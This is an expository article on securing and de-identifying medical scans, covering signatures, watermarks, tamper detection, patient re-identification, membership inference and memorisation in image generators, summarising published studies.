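Signing a scan is only useful if something checks the signature. In a hospital with both signed and unsigned scans, an attacker can alter a file and delete its signature, and the scan will look like any other unsigned one. The viewer and the diagnostic model therefore need a list of scanners that sign, and must reject any unsigned image from them. A buyer can find out in advance how a product handles signatures, because manufacturers publish a statement of which parts of DICOM it supports. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.2 2022a* (2022) requires this statement to cover when the product preserves, checks or replaces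 signatures.

When a PACS compresses or converts an image, it changes the bits, so the original signature no longer matches. If the PACS then signs the new version, the hospital is trusting the server that attackers most want to reach. Keeping the signed original as well avoids this but takes more storage.

Hospitals also keep scans for much longer than the few years a signing certificate usually lasts. One remedy is a certified timestamp, in which an outside service receives the scan's hash, adds the date and signs both. This proves that the scan existed in that form on that day, even after the scanner's certificate expires. The service's own certificate eventually expires too, so the hospital needs a new timestamp every few years.

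### Marks hidden in the image

A digital watermark is a signal hidden in an image's pixels. Unlike a signature in the file's header, it remains if someone deletes the header, and it is difficult to remove without the key.

A fragile watermark breaks when the image changes. In a simple version, the program divides a 512 × 512 slice into 1,024 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels. For each block, it calculates a 256-bit keyed code from everything except the lowest bit of each pixel, then stores the code in those lowest bits. To check the slice, the program recalculates each code. A mismatch shows which block changed, which an ordinary signature can't do. The code must also be calculated from the scan's identity and the block's position, or an attacker could copy a marked block of healthy lung over a tumour without being detected.

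This changes each value by at most one step out of 4,096 in a 12-bit image, but hospitals have been reluctant to accept any loss of quality in diagnostic images. Most designs therefore put the mark only in the background, but software can't reliably find the medically important area in every type of scan. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* raises another concern, that a model trained on some marked and some unmarked images could learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease. No standard for medical watermarks exists, and checking a mark usually requires a shared secret, which is the same weakness that keyed codes have. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical product that used watermarking.

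A robust watermark is built to survive compression and similar processing, so it can show where an image came from. It cannot prove that the image is unaltered, because it may also survive the insertion of a small tumour.

### Why a tolerant fingerprint can miss a tumour

Perceptual hashes have the same conflict. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of an image that barely changes if the image still looks the same. Hospitals might want one because a cryptographic hash no longer matches after harmless compression as well as after tampering.

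A basic perceptual hash shrinks the image to 8 × 8 cells, each holding the average brightness of its part of the picture. It records a 1 for every cell brighter than the overall average and a 0 for the rest, which gives 64 bits. Two images match if their hashes differ in only a few bits, such as five or fewer.

Suppose an attacker adds a nodule of 10 × 10 pixels to a 512 × 512 CT slice. At a common pixel size of 0.7 millimetres, it would be about 7 millimetres wide. The nodule takes up 100 of 262,144 pixels, or 0.04 per cent of the slice. Each cell of the hash covers 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, so a nodule inside one cell fills 2.4 per cent of it. On the CT scale, where air is −1,000 and water is 0, healthy lung measures about −850 and a solid nodule about 30. The nodule therefore raises the cell's average by

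0.024 × 880 ≈ 21 units

The cell's bit changes only if its average was within about 21 units of the dividing line. Even then, the altered slice passes as a match, because one different bit out of 64 is well within the tolerance. The nodules that Mirsky and colleagues added were larger, averaging 14.4 millimetres, but would still cover only about 0.15 per cent of such a slice.

A finer hash is more sensitive. With 64 × 64 cells, each cell covers 8 × 8 pixels and the nodule touches four to nine cells, so it can change up to nine of the 4,096 bits. But lossy compression also changes bits by pushing cells across the dividing line. If it changed 1 per cent of them, the hospital would have to tolerate at least 41 differences, and the nodule's nine would be too few to stand out. A program could look for clusters of changed bits, though an attacker who knew the method could adjust the nodule to disturb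 fewer cells.

Perceptual hashes are useful for finding converted or resized copies of an image, but they are poor evidence that a scan is intact. They are designed to accept images that look the same, so an invisible attack on a diagnostic model also gets past them easily.

### Looking for traces of generated tissue

Detection software needs no key or support from the scanner, so a hospital could run it on old scans and on images from elsewhere. It looks for statistical traces that a generator leaves, such as unusual grain or regular patterns in fine detail. Methods that identify a camera by its noise do not transfer directly to CT. Mirsky and colleagues tried one on their tampered scans and it failed. They attributed this to the calculation that turns X-ray measurements into a picture, which changes the noise.

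Learned detectors tend to catch scans altered by the generator they were trained on and miss those altered by others. In *HexMIL*, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) tested this on lung CTs altered by CT-GAN and three other generators, training each detector on scans from one generator and testing it on the other three. Their own detector divides every slice into small overlapping patches, scores each patch, and combines the scores to classify first the slice and then the whole scan. Its training labels show only whether a scan was altered, not where.

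HexMIL reached an average AUC of 0.92 on generators it had not trained on, compared with 0.62 to 0.83 for the other detectors. Its weakest result was 0.84. The point it weighted most heavily lay inside the altered region in about 71 per cent of cases, so it could often show a radiologist where to look. Pontorno and colleagues think the other three-dimensional networks did badly because the altered region is a tiny fraction of a scan.

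An AUC of 0.92 would not be enough for routine screening. If the scores of genuine and altered scans follow bell curves of equal width, a balanced threshold would catch about 84 per cent of the altered scans and wrongly flag about 16 per cent of the genuine ones. Raising the threshold to flag only 1 per cent of genuine scans would mean catching only about 37 per cent of the altered ones.

Removed tumours can be harder to detect than added ones. Pontorno and colleagues describe an earlier detector, Back-in-Time Diffusion, that works well on additions but struggles with removals because the filled-in area closely resembles healthy tissue. Radiologists in the CT-GAN trial who had been warned about tampering also struggled with removals. Missing a cancer is also more dangerous than reporting a false one, because a false tumour at least leads to more tests.

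All the scans in the HexMIL tests came from one public collection of lung CTs, and Pontorno and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the detector works on other body parts, scan types or scanners. Larger test collections are now available. *CTForensics* (2026) contains 75,990 CT images for testing detectors against ten generators. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) covers six types of scan and twelve generators, and its detector outperformed human experts.

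None of these results involves an attacker who knows which detector the hospital uses. A GAN trains its generator against a network that looks for fakes, so an attacker with a copy of the detector could add it to the training as a second discriminator. The attacker could also add an invisible perturbation to the altered scan to fool the detector. Detection software makes most sense for images without a signature, such as those a claimant sends to an insurer. A hospital should treat the software's result as a reason to investigate.

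### If the scanner or its key is compromised

A valid signature shows only that the file has not changed since the holder of the private key signed it. If malicious software on the scanner's computer adds a tumour before the signing step, the scanner signs the false image and every later signature check passes. This is a realistic concern because scanners rarely get software updates. In 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security reported that a line of Philips CT scanners had flaws that took little skill to exploit, including passwords built into the software.

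The private key is a second weak point. NEMA notes that service or installation engineers typically set it as part of the device's configuration, so a dishonest engineer, or anyone who copies the configuration, could steal it. The thief could then sign altered scans on any computer, and the hospital's checks would accept them as coming from the scanner. Storing the key in a chip that never releases it prevents copying, but an intruder who controls the scanner could still use the chip to sign a false image.

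When a hospital discovers that a signing key was stolen, it can revoke the key's certificate so that viewing software rejects new signatures made with it. A thief can put any date on a forged scan, so the hospital can't rely on the dates in the files to decide which older scans to trust. Only scans with a certified timestamp from before the theft remain reliable, and the hospital would need an independent copy or record to check the others. Giving each scanner its own key limits the number of scans in doubt.

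Signatures also can't protect against malicious software on the viewing workstation, which can report that a genuine scan is valid and then display something else. Before a decision as serious as lung surgery, a doctor can guard against this and against a compromised scanner by comparing the scan with the patient's earlier images, or by repeating the scan on a different machine and reading the new images on a different computer.

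## Can a scan with the name removed still be traced to the patient?

Often it can, if someone has another image of the same person with a name attached. The anatomy remains after the name is removed, and a neural network can recognise a patient's ribs or retina in images taken years apart. Identifying one person among everyone in a city is much harder, and most published success rates don't measure that.

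### What de-identification removes

Hospitals de-identify scans before sharing them for research or for training a model, which means removing whatever shows whose scan it is. Much of the work is in the DICOM header, which can hold the patient's name, identity number and date of birth, as well as examination dates, the hospital's name and the accession number that the hospital assigns to each examination. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets* advises researchers to check for all of these. Hospitals commonly replace the patient's identity with a code, so that researchers can still tell which scans come from the same patient.

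Some machines also write text into the image itself, so deleting the header doesn't remove it. Cleaning software has to find this text and paint over it. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) recount in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* that Google and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned to release 100,000 chest X-rays in 2017. The plan fell through two days before publication, when the NIH warned that the images still contained personal information. If every X-ray in a collection of that size carried a name and a cleaning program missed one in a thousand, 100 X-rays would still show the patient's name.

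CT and MRI scans of the head record the skin as well as the brain, so ordinary software can display the patient's face. These scans therefore need a further step called defacing, which removes, blurs or replaces the face.

The written report also needs its identifying details removed. Maier (2026) points out in *The Text Beside the Image* that hospitals put most of their effort into the image, although the report is the part that contains the name. He and his colleagues tested 15 programs that find identifying details in clinical text and concluded that replacing those details has become very safe if enough programs are used together.

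### What the law asks for

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, lets hospitals share de-identified data freely and accepts two methods of de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must not actually know that the remaining information could identify the patient. One of the 18 is full-face photographs "and any comparable images", and *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* records a discussion of whether a brain scan counts as comparable. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert must find that the risk of identification is very small. The government has not set a number for "very small", and experts have few tools for assessing images. A recent procedure for grading the risk, *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, excludes images because they are too complex.

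US government-funded research on people must also follow the Common Rule, which covers data if the researcher can "readily" work out who a person is. In *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024) judged that defaced brain scans with coded identities satisfy both HIPAA and the Common Rule. They note that, according to government guidance, reading about face-matching studies does not give a hospital "actual knowledge" that its own scans are identifiable.

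Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter. It exempts only anonymous data, and a regulator must consider every means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. Jwa and colleagues think that coded, defaced scans would count as pseudonymised at best, so they would still be personal data and all the usual rules would apply. Hospitals in Boston and Berlin could therefore have different legal duties for the same scan, even if they prepared it in the same way.

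### How a network matches two scans

A matching network turns each scan into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A program then compares the vectors, often by the angle between them:

similarity = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|),  distance = 1 − similarity

Here |u| is the length of vector u. For example, if each scan were represented by only two numbers, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 and a distance of 0.04, so the program would probably attribute them to one patient. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) would have a similarity of 0.

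Training uses several scans of each patient and adjusts the network's weights until scans of the same person lie close together and scans of different people lie far apart. The network learns which features differ between people but stay the same across one person's scans, so it also works on people it has never seen. A related design, the siamese network, has two identical branches that each process one scan, and further layers that combine the results into a single score for "same person".

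### Faces, ribs and retinas

Commercial face-recognition software can match a head MRI to photographs of the patient, without a specially built network. For *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (2019), Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues photographed 84 volunteers who had had a head MRI in the previous three months. They rebuilt each face from the scan, made ten photograph-like images of it, and gave these to Microsoft's face-recognition service. Given a volunteer's real photographs, the service ranked the correct scan first for 70 of the 84 people (83 per cent) and in the top five for 95 per cent. Software from 2008 had matched 27.5 per cent of faces rebuilt from CT.

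Jwa and colleagues report a 97 per cent match rate for intact scans in a follow-up with 157 people. Microsoft has since restricted its service, but free software still works. In *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*, Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) used it to correctly match 58 to 59 per cent of 182 people.

Chest X-rays can be matched to the same patient even though they show no face. Packhäuser and colleagues trained a siamese network on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients and tested it on patients held out from training. It reached an AUC of 0.994 at deciding whether two X-rays showed the same person. A version that missed fewer matches recognised 97 per cent of pairs taken less than a year apart and 86 per cent of pairs taken twelve years apart. New disease between the two X-rays made almost no difference.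 Heat maps highlighted the ribs and the outline of the lungs, which a hospital can't blur without ruining the X-ray. Without further training, the network reached an AUC of 0.987 on another large collection.

In *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images*, Ueda, Ogawa and Ishida (2024) wanted to catch scans filed under the wrong patient. They used scout images, the flat overview pictures that a CT scanner takes before the main scan. Their network turned each image into 1,280 numbers, which they used to compare follow-up images of 1,291 patients with earlier images of 4,808. The best match was the right patient 90.7 per cent of the time. The rate was 92.9 per cent when both scanners came from the same manufacturer and 85.9 per cent when they didn't. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers compared settings on the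 test images and all the scans were taken within about 14 months.

A systematic review from 2026 covers more kinds of image. It included 22 experimental studies, nine of them on medical imaging, according to InfoOggi's *Intelligenza artificiale negli ospedali, i cinque rischi per la privacy dei pazienti*, a news report on the review. Re-identification was the most studied risk, with 12 studies. One system identified the patient behind images of tissue slides with up to 80 per cent accuracy. General-purpose foundation models re-identified 26 to 46 per cent of patients, and systems built for a specific task reached 94 per cent on optical coherence tomography, which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. These percentages can't be compared directly, because a match rate depends on how many patients the system had to choose between.

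Most of these experiments counted an attack as successful if it linked two images of the same person, even if neither image was named. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* calls this "pseudo-reidentification", because the attacker still needs an outside source that ties one of the images to a name. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) makes the same distinction. It tests whether scans can be linked to the same research subject, and assumes the attacker has the information needed to identify that person. An attacker can often use a public photograph to put a name to a face, but matching ribs requires a named X-ray, which few people outside a hospital or an insurer would have.

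### From a test set to a city

Suppose an attacker does have a named X-ray and compares it with one image of each of the 30,805 patients in the public collection. At the threshold that Packhäuser and colleagues report, their best network recognises 92.9 per cent of same-patient pairs and wrongly matches 1.8 per cent of the others. If the named person is in the collection, the attacker can expect

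0.93 true matches and 30,804 × 0.0178 ≈ 548 false ones

so any single match has about a 1 in 590 chance of being right, despite the AUC of 0.994.

The attacker can do better by looking only at the most similar image. When Packhäuser and colleagues ranked images by similarity, the first one came from the right patient 99.6 per cent of the time. But a ranking always has a first image, even if the collection contains none from the target patient. To reject such images, the attacker needs a similarity threshold that gives fewer than one false match in 30,804 comparisons. The test used 50,000 pairs from different patients, which is barely enough to measure an error rate that low.

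The experiment by Schwarz and colleagues also used a closed set, since every photographed volunteer had a scan among the 84. Jwa and colleagues simulated what happens as the number of candidates grows. They gave each imaginary person 1,000 random features, added noise until the match rate among 157 people equalled the rate in the follow-up study, and then enlarged the population. Their example was a study of adults aged 20 to 49 in the Pittsburgh area.

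| Candidates | What the attacker knows | Defaced scan | Defaced scan with an average face pasted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | The person is in the test set | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| 6,500 | Sex, race, age within five years | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 70,000 | Sex, age within five years | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 865,000 | Age between 20 and 49 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

In the last column, the attacker fills in the part of the face that defacing removed, probably because face-recognition software works better on a complete face. Jwa and colleagues call 8.6 per cent concerning. Shared brain scans also often come with the subject's exact age, which would narrow the pool of candidates further.

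The simulation left out scans with the face intact, which are easier to match. Software that matches 97 per cent of faces among 157 people would still match about 80 per cent among 6,500 and 45 per cent among 865,000, if the scores of right and wrong matches follow bell curves of equal width. That assumption comes close to reproducing the last column. Real populations contain relatives and lookalikes, so the true rates are probably lower, and the attacker would need a labelled photograph of nearly everyone in the city. Even so, these rates are far too high for a hospital to post head scans online with the faces left in.

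The size of the city also doesn't matter if the attacker already knows that a particular person took part in a study of 157 people. The attacker then only has to find one known face among the participants, and the closed-set rates apply. A spouse, an employer or a journalist could know this.

### What protection costs research

The defacing tool QuickShear blanks everything beyond a plane in front of the brain. PyDeface aligns the head with a template and blanks the area where the face should be, while mri_reface replaces the face with an average one. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing privacy and performance*, ran all three on 400 MRI and 200 CT scans of the head, then tested how well AI programs performed on the defaced scans. The segmentation score measures how closely a program's outline of the brain's fluid-filled spaces matched a specialist's, with 1 for a perfect match.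 Three doctors also rated computer-written CT reports from 1 to 6 without knowing which scans had been defaced.

| | Face still visible | Other anatomy damaged | Segmentation score | Doctors' rating of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scans | – | – | 0.98 | 4.75 |
| QuickShear | 14–19% | 5–8% | 0.90 | 2.16 |
| PyDeface | 5–10% | 3–4% | 0.91 | 2.13 |
| mri_reface | 0% | 0% | 0.95 | 2.35 |

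Wang and colleagues recommend mri_reface and describe its report quality as stable. Their automatic scores, which count words shared with the original report, support that, but doctors' ratings fell by half with every tool. The ratings matter more, since a report can share most of its words with the correct one and still give the wrong diagnosis. Replacing the face seems to be the least damaging method, but it can still do a lot of damage. The damage may be worse in radiotherapy research on head and neck cancer, where the tissue near the face can be what researchers want to study.

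The zero in the "face still visible" column also doesn't prove that patients are unrecognisable. Staff inspected the scans by eye, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Image generators can now fill in a removed face. Vanderbilt University's *Pitfalls of defacing whole head MRI* (2025) describes one that worked even on scan collections it had not been trained on. The same study found that defacing destroyed useful information, since researchers could predict shin muscle density from intact head scans but not from defaced ones. *Red Teaming mri_reface* later tested the same kind of attack and found that replacing the face with an average one gave better protection than leaving a blank gap, because the attacker can't easily tell where the replaced region ends.

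The Vanderbilt researchers propose publishing only the brain, together with measurements of the face and skull taken beforehand. This removes the face completely, but *Modified MRI Anonymization (De-Facing) for Improved MEG Coregistration* warns that the folds of the brain would probably still identify someone whose other scans are available. *Diffusional magnetic resonance imaging anonymizing with variational autoencoder* (HEP Journals, 2026) describes a method that aims to make the whole brain image harder to link to a patient while keeping its lesions. The resulting images would be of little use for studying the brain's normal shape.

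Controlled access restricts who can get a scan without altering the scan itself. Researchers apply, show their credentials and sign an agreement not to identify anyone. This takes time and excludes people without an institution behind them. It also depends on everyone keeping the agreement, and copies of restricted collections such as MIMIC can still leak. Jwa and colleagues oppose requiring controlled access for all brain scans, arguing that it would add little privacy because match rates for defaced scans are already low. Their argument is convincing for a defaced scan published with an age and a sex, but much weaker when the scan comes with a psychiatric diagnosis or genetic data, or when the study is small enough for neighbours to know who took part.

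## What does a trained model reveal about the patients it learned from?

A hospital that restricts access to its scans may still share a model trained on them. The model can reveal whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data, because models tend to be slightly more confident about scans they trained on. For most patients the difference is too small to use, but for a few, an attacker can tell almost with certainty that their scans were used. Image generators can reveal more, since some reproduce training scans nearly unchanged.

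### Testing whether a scan was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a scan and its correct diagnosis. The attacker submits the scan to the model and notes the probability it gives to that diagnosis. A high probability is weak evidence that the model trained on the scan, since any good model will be confident about an obvious pneumonia. The attacker also needs to know how confident the model would have been without that scan in its training data.

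Reference models provide the comparison. The attacker trains a number of models on similar scans, and includes the target scan in the training data of about half of them. Shokri and co-workers introduced an early version of this method in 2017, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026). In the modern version, which Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026) set out in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, the attacker converts each probability p into a score s = ln(p / (1 − p)), because these scores roughly follow a bell curve. The reference models that trained on the scan give one curve, with mean μ_in and spread σ_in. The others give a second curve, with mean μ_out and spread σ_out. The attacker then takes the target model's own score s and calculates the likelihood ratio:

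Λ = (height of the "in" curve at s) / (height of the "out" curve at s)

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other test based on this score identifies more training scans at the same false-alarm rate.

Suppose reference models that never saw a scan give it a mean score of 2.0 (a probability of 88 per cent) with a spread of 0.6, and those that trained on it give it a mean of 3.5 (97 per cent) with a spread of 0.5. A probability of 97 per cent for the correct diagnosis from the target model is then about 25 times as likely if that model trained on the scan as if it did not. An attacker who started with a 50 per cent probability that the patient was in the training data can now be 96 per cent sure. If only one person in 1,000 from the area was in the data, the same result gives a probability of about 2 per cent, so an attacker who concluded that the patient was in it would usually be wrong.

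The two curves tend to be further apart when a model has overfitted, meaning it does much better on its training data than on new data. This makes small hospital collections more exposed than collections of millions of scans.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose an attacker can identify 100 of 10,000 patients with certainty and has to guess for the other 9,900. The attacker can expect 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 correct answers, an accuracy of 50.5 per cent. Pure guessing typically gives an accuracy within about half a percentage point of 50 per cent, so an auditor who looked only at average accuracy could not tell this model from one that leaks nothing.

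In June 2026, a team from Imperial College London and two German institutions, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and the Hasso Plattner Institute, published an audit that measured the risk patient by patient. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, used seven collections: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, retinal images, skin photographs, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and emergency department records. For each collection they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that about 100 models had trained on any given patient and 100 had not. They then calculated how well an attacker could separate the two groups using a single record:

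AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the example above, the AUC is Φ(1.92) = 0.97, so 97 per cent of the time a model trained on the scan would be more confident about it than a model trained without it. Each patient's score is the highest AUC among their records, because identifying one record is enough to identify the patient. This slightly raises the scores of people with many records. The mammogram collection has about 18 images per patient, so chance alone could raise a patient's score from 0.5 to roughly 0.57, but not close to 0.95.

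In every collection, the attack's average success was close to guessing, but it worked almost perfectly on a small group of patients. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle said in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

More powerful models exposed more patients. On skin photographs, the share of images with an AUC of at least 0.95 was zero for the smallest network, 1 in 10,000 for a larger one, 1 in 1,000 for a transformer and 1 in 10 for the same transformer trained on images of 128 × 128 pixels instead of 64 × 64. The last and largest jump came from sharper images, although Knolle and colleagues attribute the overall trend to model capacity. They also did not retune the training settings for each size, which may have made the larger networks leak more than necessary. Most of the audit used 64 × 64 images, far smaller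 than hospitals use, so it may understate the risk from full-size scans.

Patients from small groups were more exposed. Knolle and colleagues compared the 1 per cent of records most vulnerable to the attack with the whole collection. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were nearly 13 times as common in the vulnerable group, even though the models were trained only to estimate breast density. Extremely dense breasts were more than eight times as common. In the emergency records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared more than twice as often as expected, and Black patients 31 per cent more often. This is likely because a model can learn a common pattern from thousands of patients but must learn a rare one from only a few. But the link between group size and risk was only weak to moderate, so rarity does not fully explain the differences.

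### What the attacker must already hold

In TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Georgios Kaissis, one of the study's senior researchers, says an attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the patient's data (perhaps from a cyberattack), and computers running models based on similar data.

The third requirement can be easy to meet. LiRA, an older attack, needs more than 100 reference models, but the newer RMIA needs only one or two because it also compares the target scan with many other scans. Knolle and colleagues ran RMIA against two public chest X-ray models using a single ready-made reference model, a setup that does not require a graphics processor. The average AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. However, the scans from inside and outside the training data came from different hospitals, so the attack may partly have detected differences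 between the hospitals' X-rays.

Obtaining the patient's data is harder, but an attacker may not need all of it. Some patients in the emergency records remained easy to identify from little more than their age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. For some ECG patients, one of the usual 12 signals was enough. The audit did not test parts of images in a similar way.

### Does it matter that someone was in the training data?

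An attacker who already has a scan can often see the disease in it, and learning that the scan was in a broad training set may add nothing. If a hospital trains a model on all its chest X-rays, the attack reveals only that the patient once had a chest X-ray there. Ben Glocker, one of the researchers, accepts in Ruth Ntumba's account for Imperial that membership in a broad population may reveal little, but says it can directly expose sensitive medical information if the training patients all have a particular disease.

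Knolle's example is a model that predicts from routine blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. The blood tests do not show that a person has cancer, but everyone in the training data had it. He imagines a former cancer patient who applies for extra health insurance years after recovering. The insurer has learned through a data broker that the applicant's records helped train a tumour model, and raises the premium without explanation. The case is hypothetical, but every step in it is plausible.

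Membership in the training data of a model that detects a disease does not prove that a patient has it, because the model must also learn from people without it. If half the training patients were healthy, membership would suggest a 50 per cent chance of disease, which is still 500 times the normal risk for a condition that affects one person in 1,000. Models that grade a disease or predict how patients will respond to treatment pose the clearest privacy risk, because they usually train only on patients who have it.

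Medical reasoning is also easy to mistake for a leak. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that continues a patient's coded medical history. Given only age and sex, the model predicted sensitive diagnoses, such as infections or mental illness, little better than by guessing. It did better when given more of a patient's history, but not always because it had memorized the patient's record. For example, it predicted HIV for someone with a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. The case that worried the researchers was a 48-year-old with a history of falls. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 per cent of its continuations for this patient, without any obvious clue.

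### When the patient comes back

Memorisation can also harm a patient without any attacker. In September 2026, Knolle, Menten and colleagues reported in *Memorisation bias in medical AI* that training a model on a patient's old records can change its predictions on that patient's new ones. They tested this on two collections of ECGs, one of chest X-rays and one of emergency records. As in the earlier audit, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, but used only earlier records, then compared the models' predictions on the same patients' later records.

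Most of the shifts were small, but a few exceeded 70 percentage points, and some appeared in ECGs taken more than 25 years after the last one used in training. When the researchers split the models at random instead, no record showed a significant change. The models' predictions were biased towards the patient's earlier state of health. They missed more conditions that were new to the patient and did better than they should have on patients whose health had not changed.

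The study found a modest number of missed diagnoses, and the researchers deliberately enriched the test with new conditions, so it does not show how often this would happen in a clinic. Still, models are commonly used on the populations they were trained on. Germany's breast screening programme uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens. A woman whose healthy mammograms helped to train the model could return with a tumour, and de-identification makes it hard for the clinic to know that her scans were used.

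The result also matters for membership inference because an attacker might be able to use a later scan of the patient instead of the one in the training data, though this would work much less often. With one type of model trained on the emergency records, membership significantly changed the predictions for 94 per cent of the training records but 2 per cent of the same patients' later records.

### Rebuilding a scan from a model's internal signals

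In model inversion, an attacker tries to recover the training images. The simplest method is to start with a blank image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the model's score for one answer. This is the same calculation used to make an adversarial example, but without a limit on how much the pixels can change. The result can resemble a person's face if the answer is that person's name, but it is more likely to be a blur of common features if the answer is "pneumonia", which covers thousands of patients.

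Subbanna, Wilms and colleagues (2021) tried a different version on brain MRI in *An Analysis of the Vulnerability of Two Common Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Segmentation Techniques*. The networks they attacked outline parts of the brain. The first half of such a network, the encoder, compresses a scan X into a smaller set of numbers, Enc(X), and the second half turns those numbers into an outline. The attacker trains a new second half, D, to turn the numbers back into the scan, by minimising

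the average of |D(Enc(X)) − X|²

over other scans that the attacker has. Subbanna and colleagues had 40 scans. They used 10 to train the outlining network and gave the other 30 to the attacker, then repeated this until each scan had served once as private training data.

The rebuilt images were blurred. When the scans showed only the brain, the images averaged 0.73 for the U-Net network design and 0.61 for SegNet on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. With the skull and scalp included, the scores fell to 0.50 and 0.43. Even so, the U-Net reconstruction was closest to the correct patient's scan in 30 of 40 cases.

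In this early demonstration, Subbanna and colleagues gave the attacker a large advantage by assuming access to the compressed numbers for the private scans, which normally come from running those scans through the encoder. They suggested ways to approximate the numbers but did not test them. Every scan also trained either the outlining network or the attacker's, so the experiment could not show whether scans outside the training data would be just as easy to rebuild. It is better evidence that a hospital should protect the compressed numbers like patient data than that training scans can be recovered from a model's weights. Attackers who can see the updates exchanged during federated learning have more information and can attempt gradient inversion.

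### Image generators that copy their training scans

Some researchers hope to share synthetic scans in place of real ones. Many recent generators are diffusion models, which are trained to remove random noise added to real scans. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A large network can become very good at removing noise from its training scans by learning to restore those exact scans. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which diffusion models memorised up to 59 per cent of their training images.

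In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on four kinds of scan and generated as many images as there were training scans. They then used a separate network to search for generated images that closely matched a training scan, including rotated or flipped copies. The table shows the results for the generator design that radiologists rated best overall.

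| Training data | Number of scans | Training scans reproduced | Generated images that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT of heart arteries | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| X-rays | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

These counts include some false alarms and many imperfect copies. When Dar and colleagues ran the same check on X-rays that the generator had never seen, the check flagged 5.9 per cent of them as reproduced. Two experts also inspected 50 of the copied X-rays. Apart from changes such as rotation or brightness, one judged 6 to be exact and the other 13. Most of the others had small differences, such as a missing blood vessel. If the sample is typical, about 7 to 14 per cent of all the generated X-rays were exact copies. Of 25 copied heart CTs, one expert judged 16 to be exact and the other 22.

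A synthetic image that copies a patient's scan can still identify the patient even if a blood vessel is missing. *MemControl* (2024), a study of ways to reduce memorisation, describes how an attacker could link a synthetic image to a real patient with a patient-matching network, like those that recognise people by their ribs.

Training on more scans lowers each patient's risk, but can raise the number of patients exposed. When Dar and colleagues increased the X-ray collection from 5,000 to 20,000 with the same number of passes through the data, the share of scans reproduced fell from about 54 to 18 per cent, but the number reproduced rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. Random flips and small rotations during training cut the share for the X-ray model from 32.6 to 5.6 per cent, about the level of false alarms, but only from 40.5 to 36.0 per cent for the heart CTs.

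A developer may not notice that a generator is copying its training data, because the usual quality scores reward images that resemble real ones. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) explains that these scores can improve as a generator copies more. Choosing the generator with the best score could therefore mean choosing the one that copies most.

Some generators make an image from a written description, and an unusual description can call up a particular training image. Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, looked for such descriptions in the reports that accompany the MIMIC chest X-rays. For each one, he compared the noise that the generator predicted with the description, ε(x_t, prompt), and without it, ε(x_t, empty), over all T steps:

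d = (1/T) × Σ |ε(x_t, prompt) − ε(x_t, empty)|

A large d means that the description largely determines the image, whatever random noise it started from. Dutt examined the 1 per cent of descriptions with the largest d and found that the part contributing most was the row of underscores that replaces names and dates in the reports, which appears in 21,373 different descriptions. A step meant to protect patients may therefore make their scans easier to retrieve. Deleting the underscores or replacing them with random words or numbers hardly changed the results. Dutt compared the generated images with one another rather than with the original scans, so his study identifies which descriptions to worry about but does not measure how many patients they expose.

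Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, planted artificial marks in a few training images to see what diffusion models would do with a rare feature. The models either never produced the mark or reproduced the whole training image that contained it, when ideally they would have learned the mark and used it in new images. Unusual descriptions made copying more likely. With ordinary descriptions, the mark disappeared even when it appeared repeatedly in the training data. If real rare features behave the same way, synthetic scans will be least useful or least private for patients with rare conditions.

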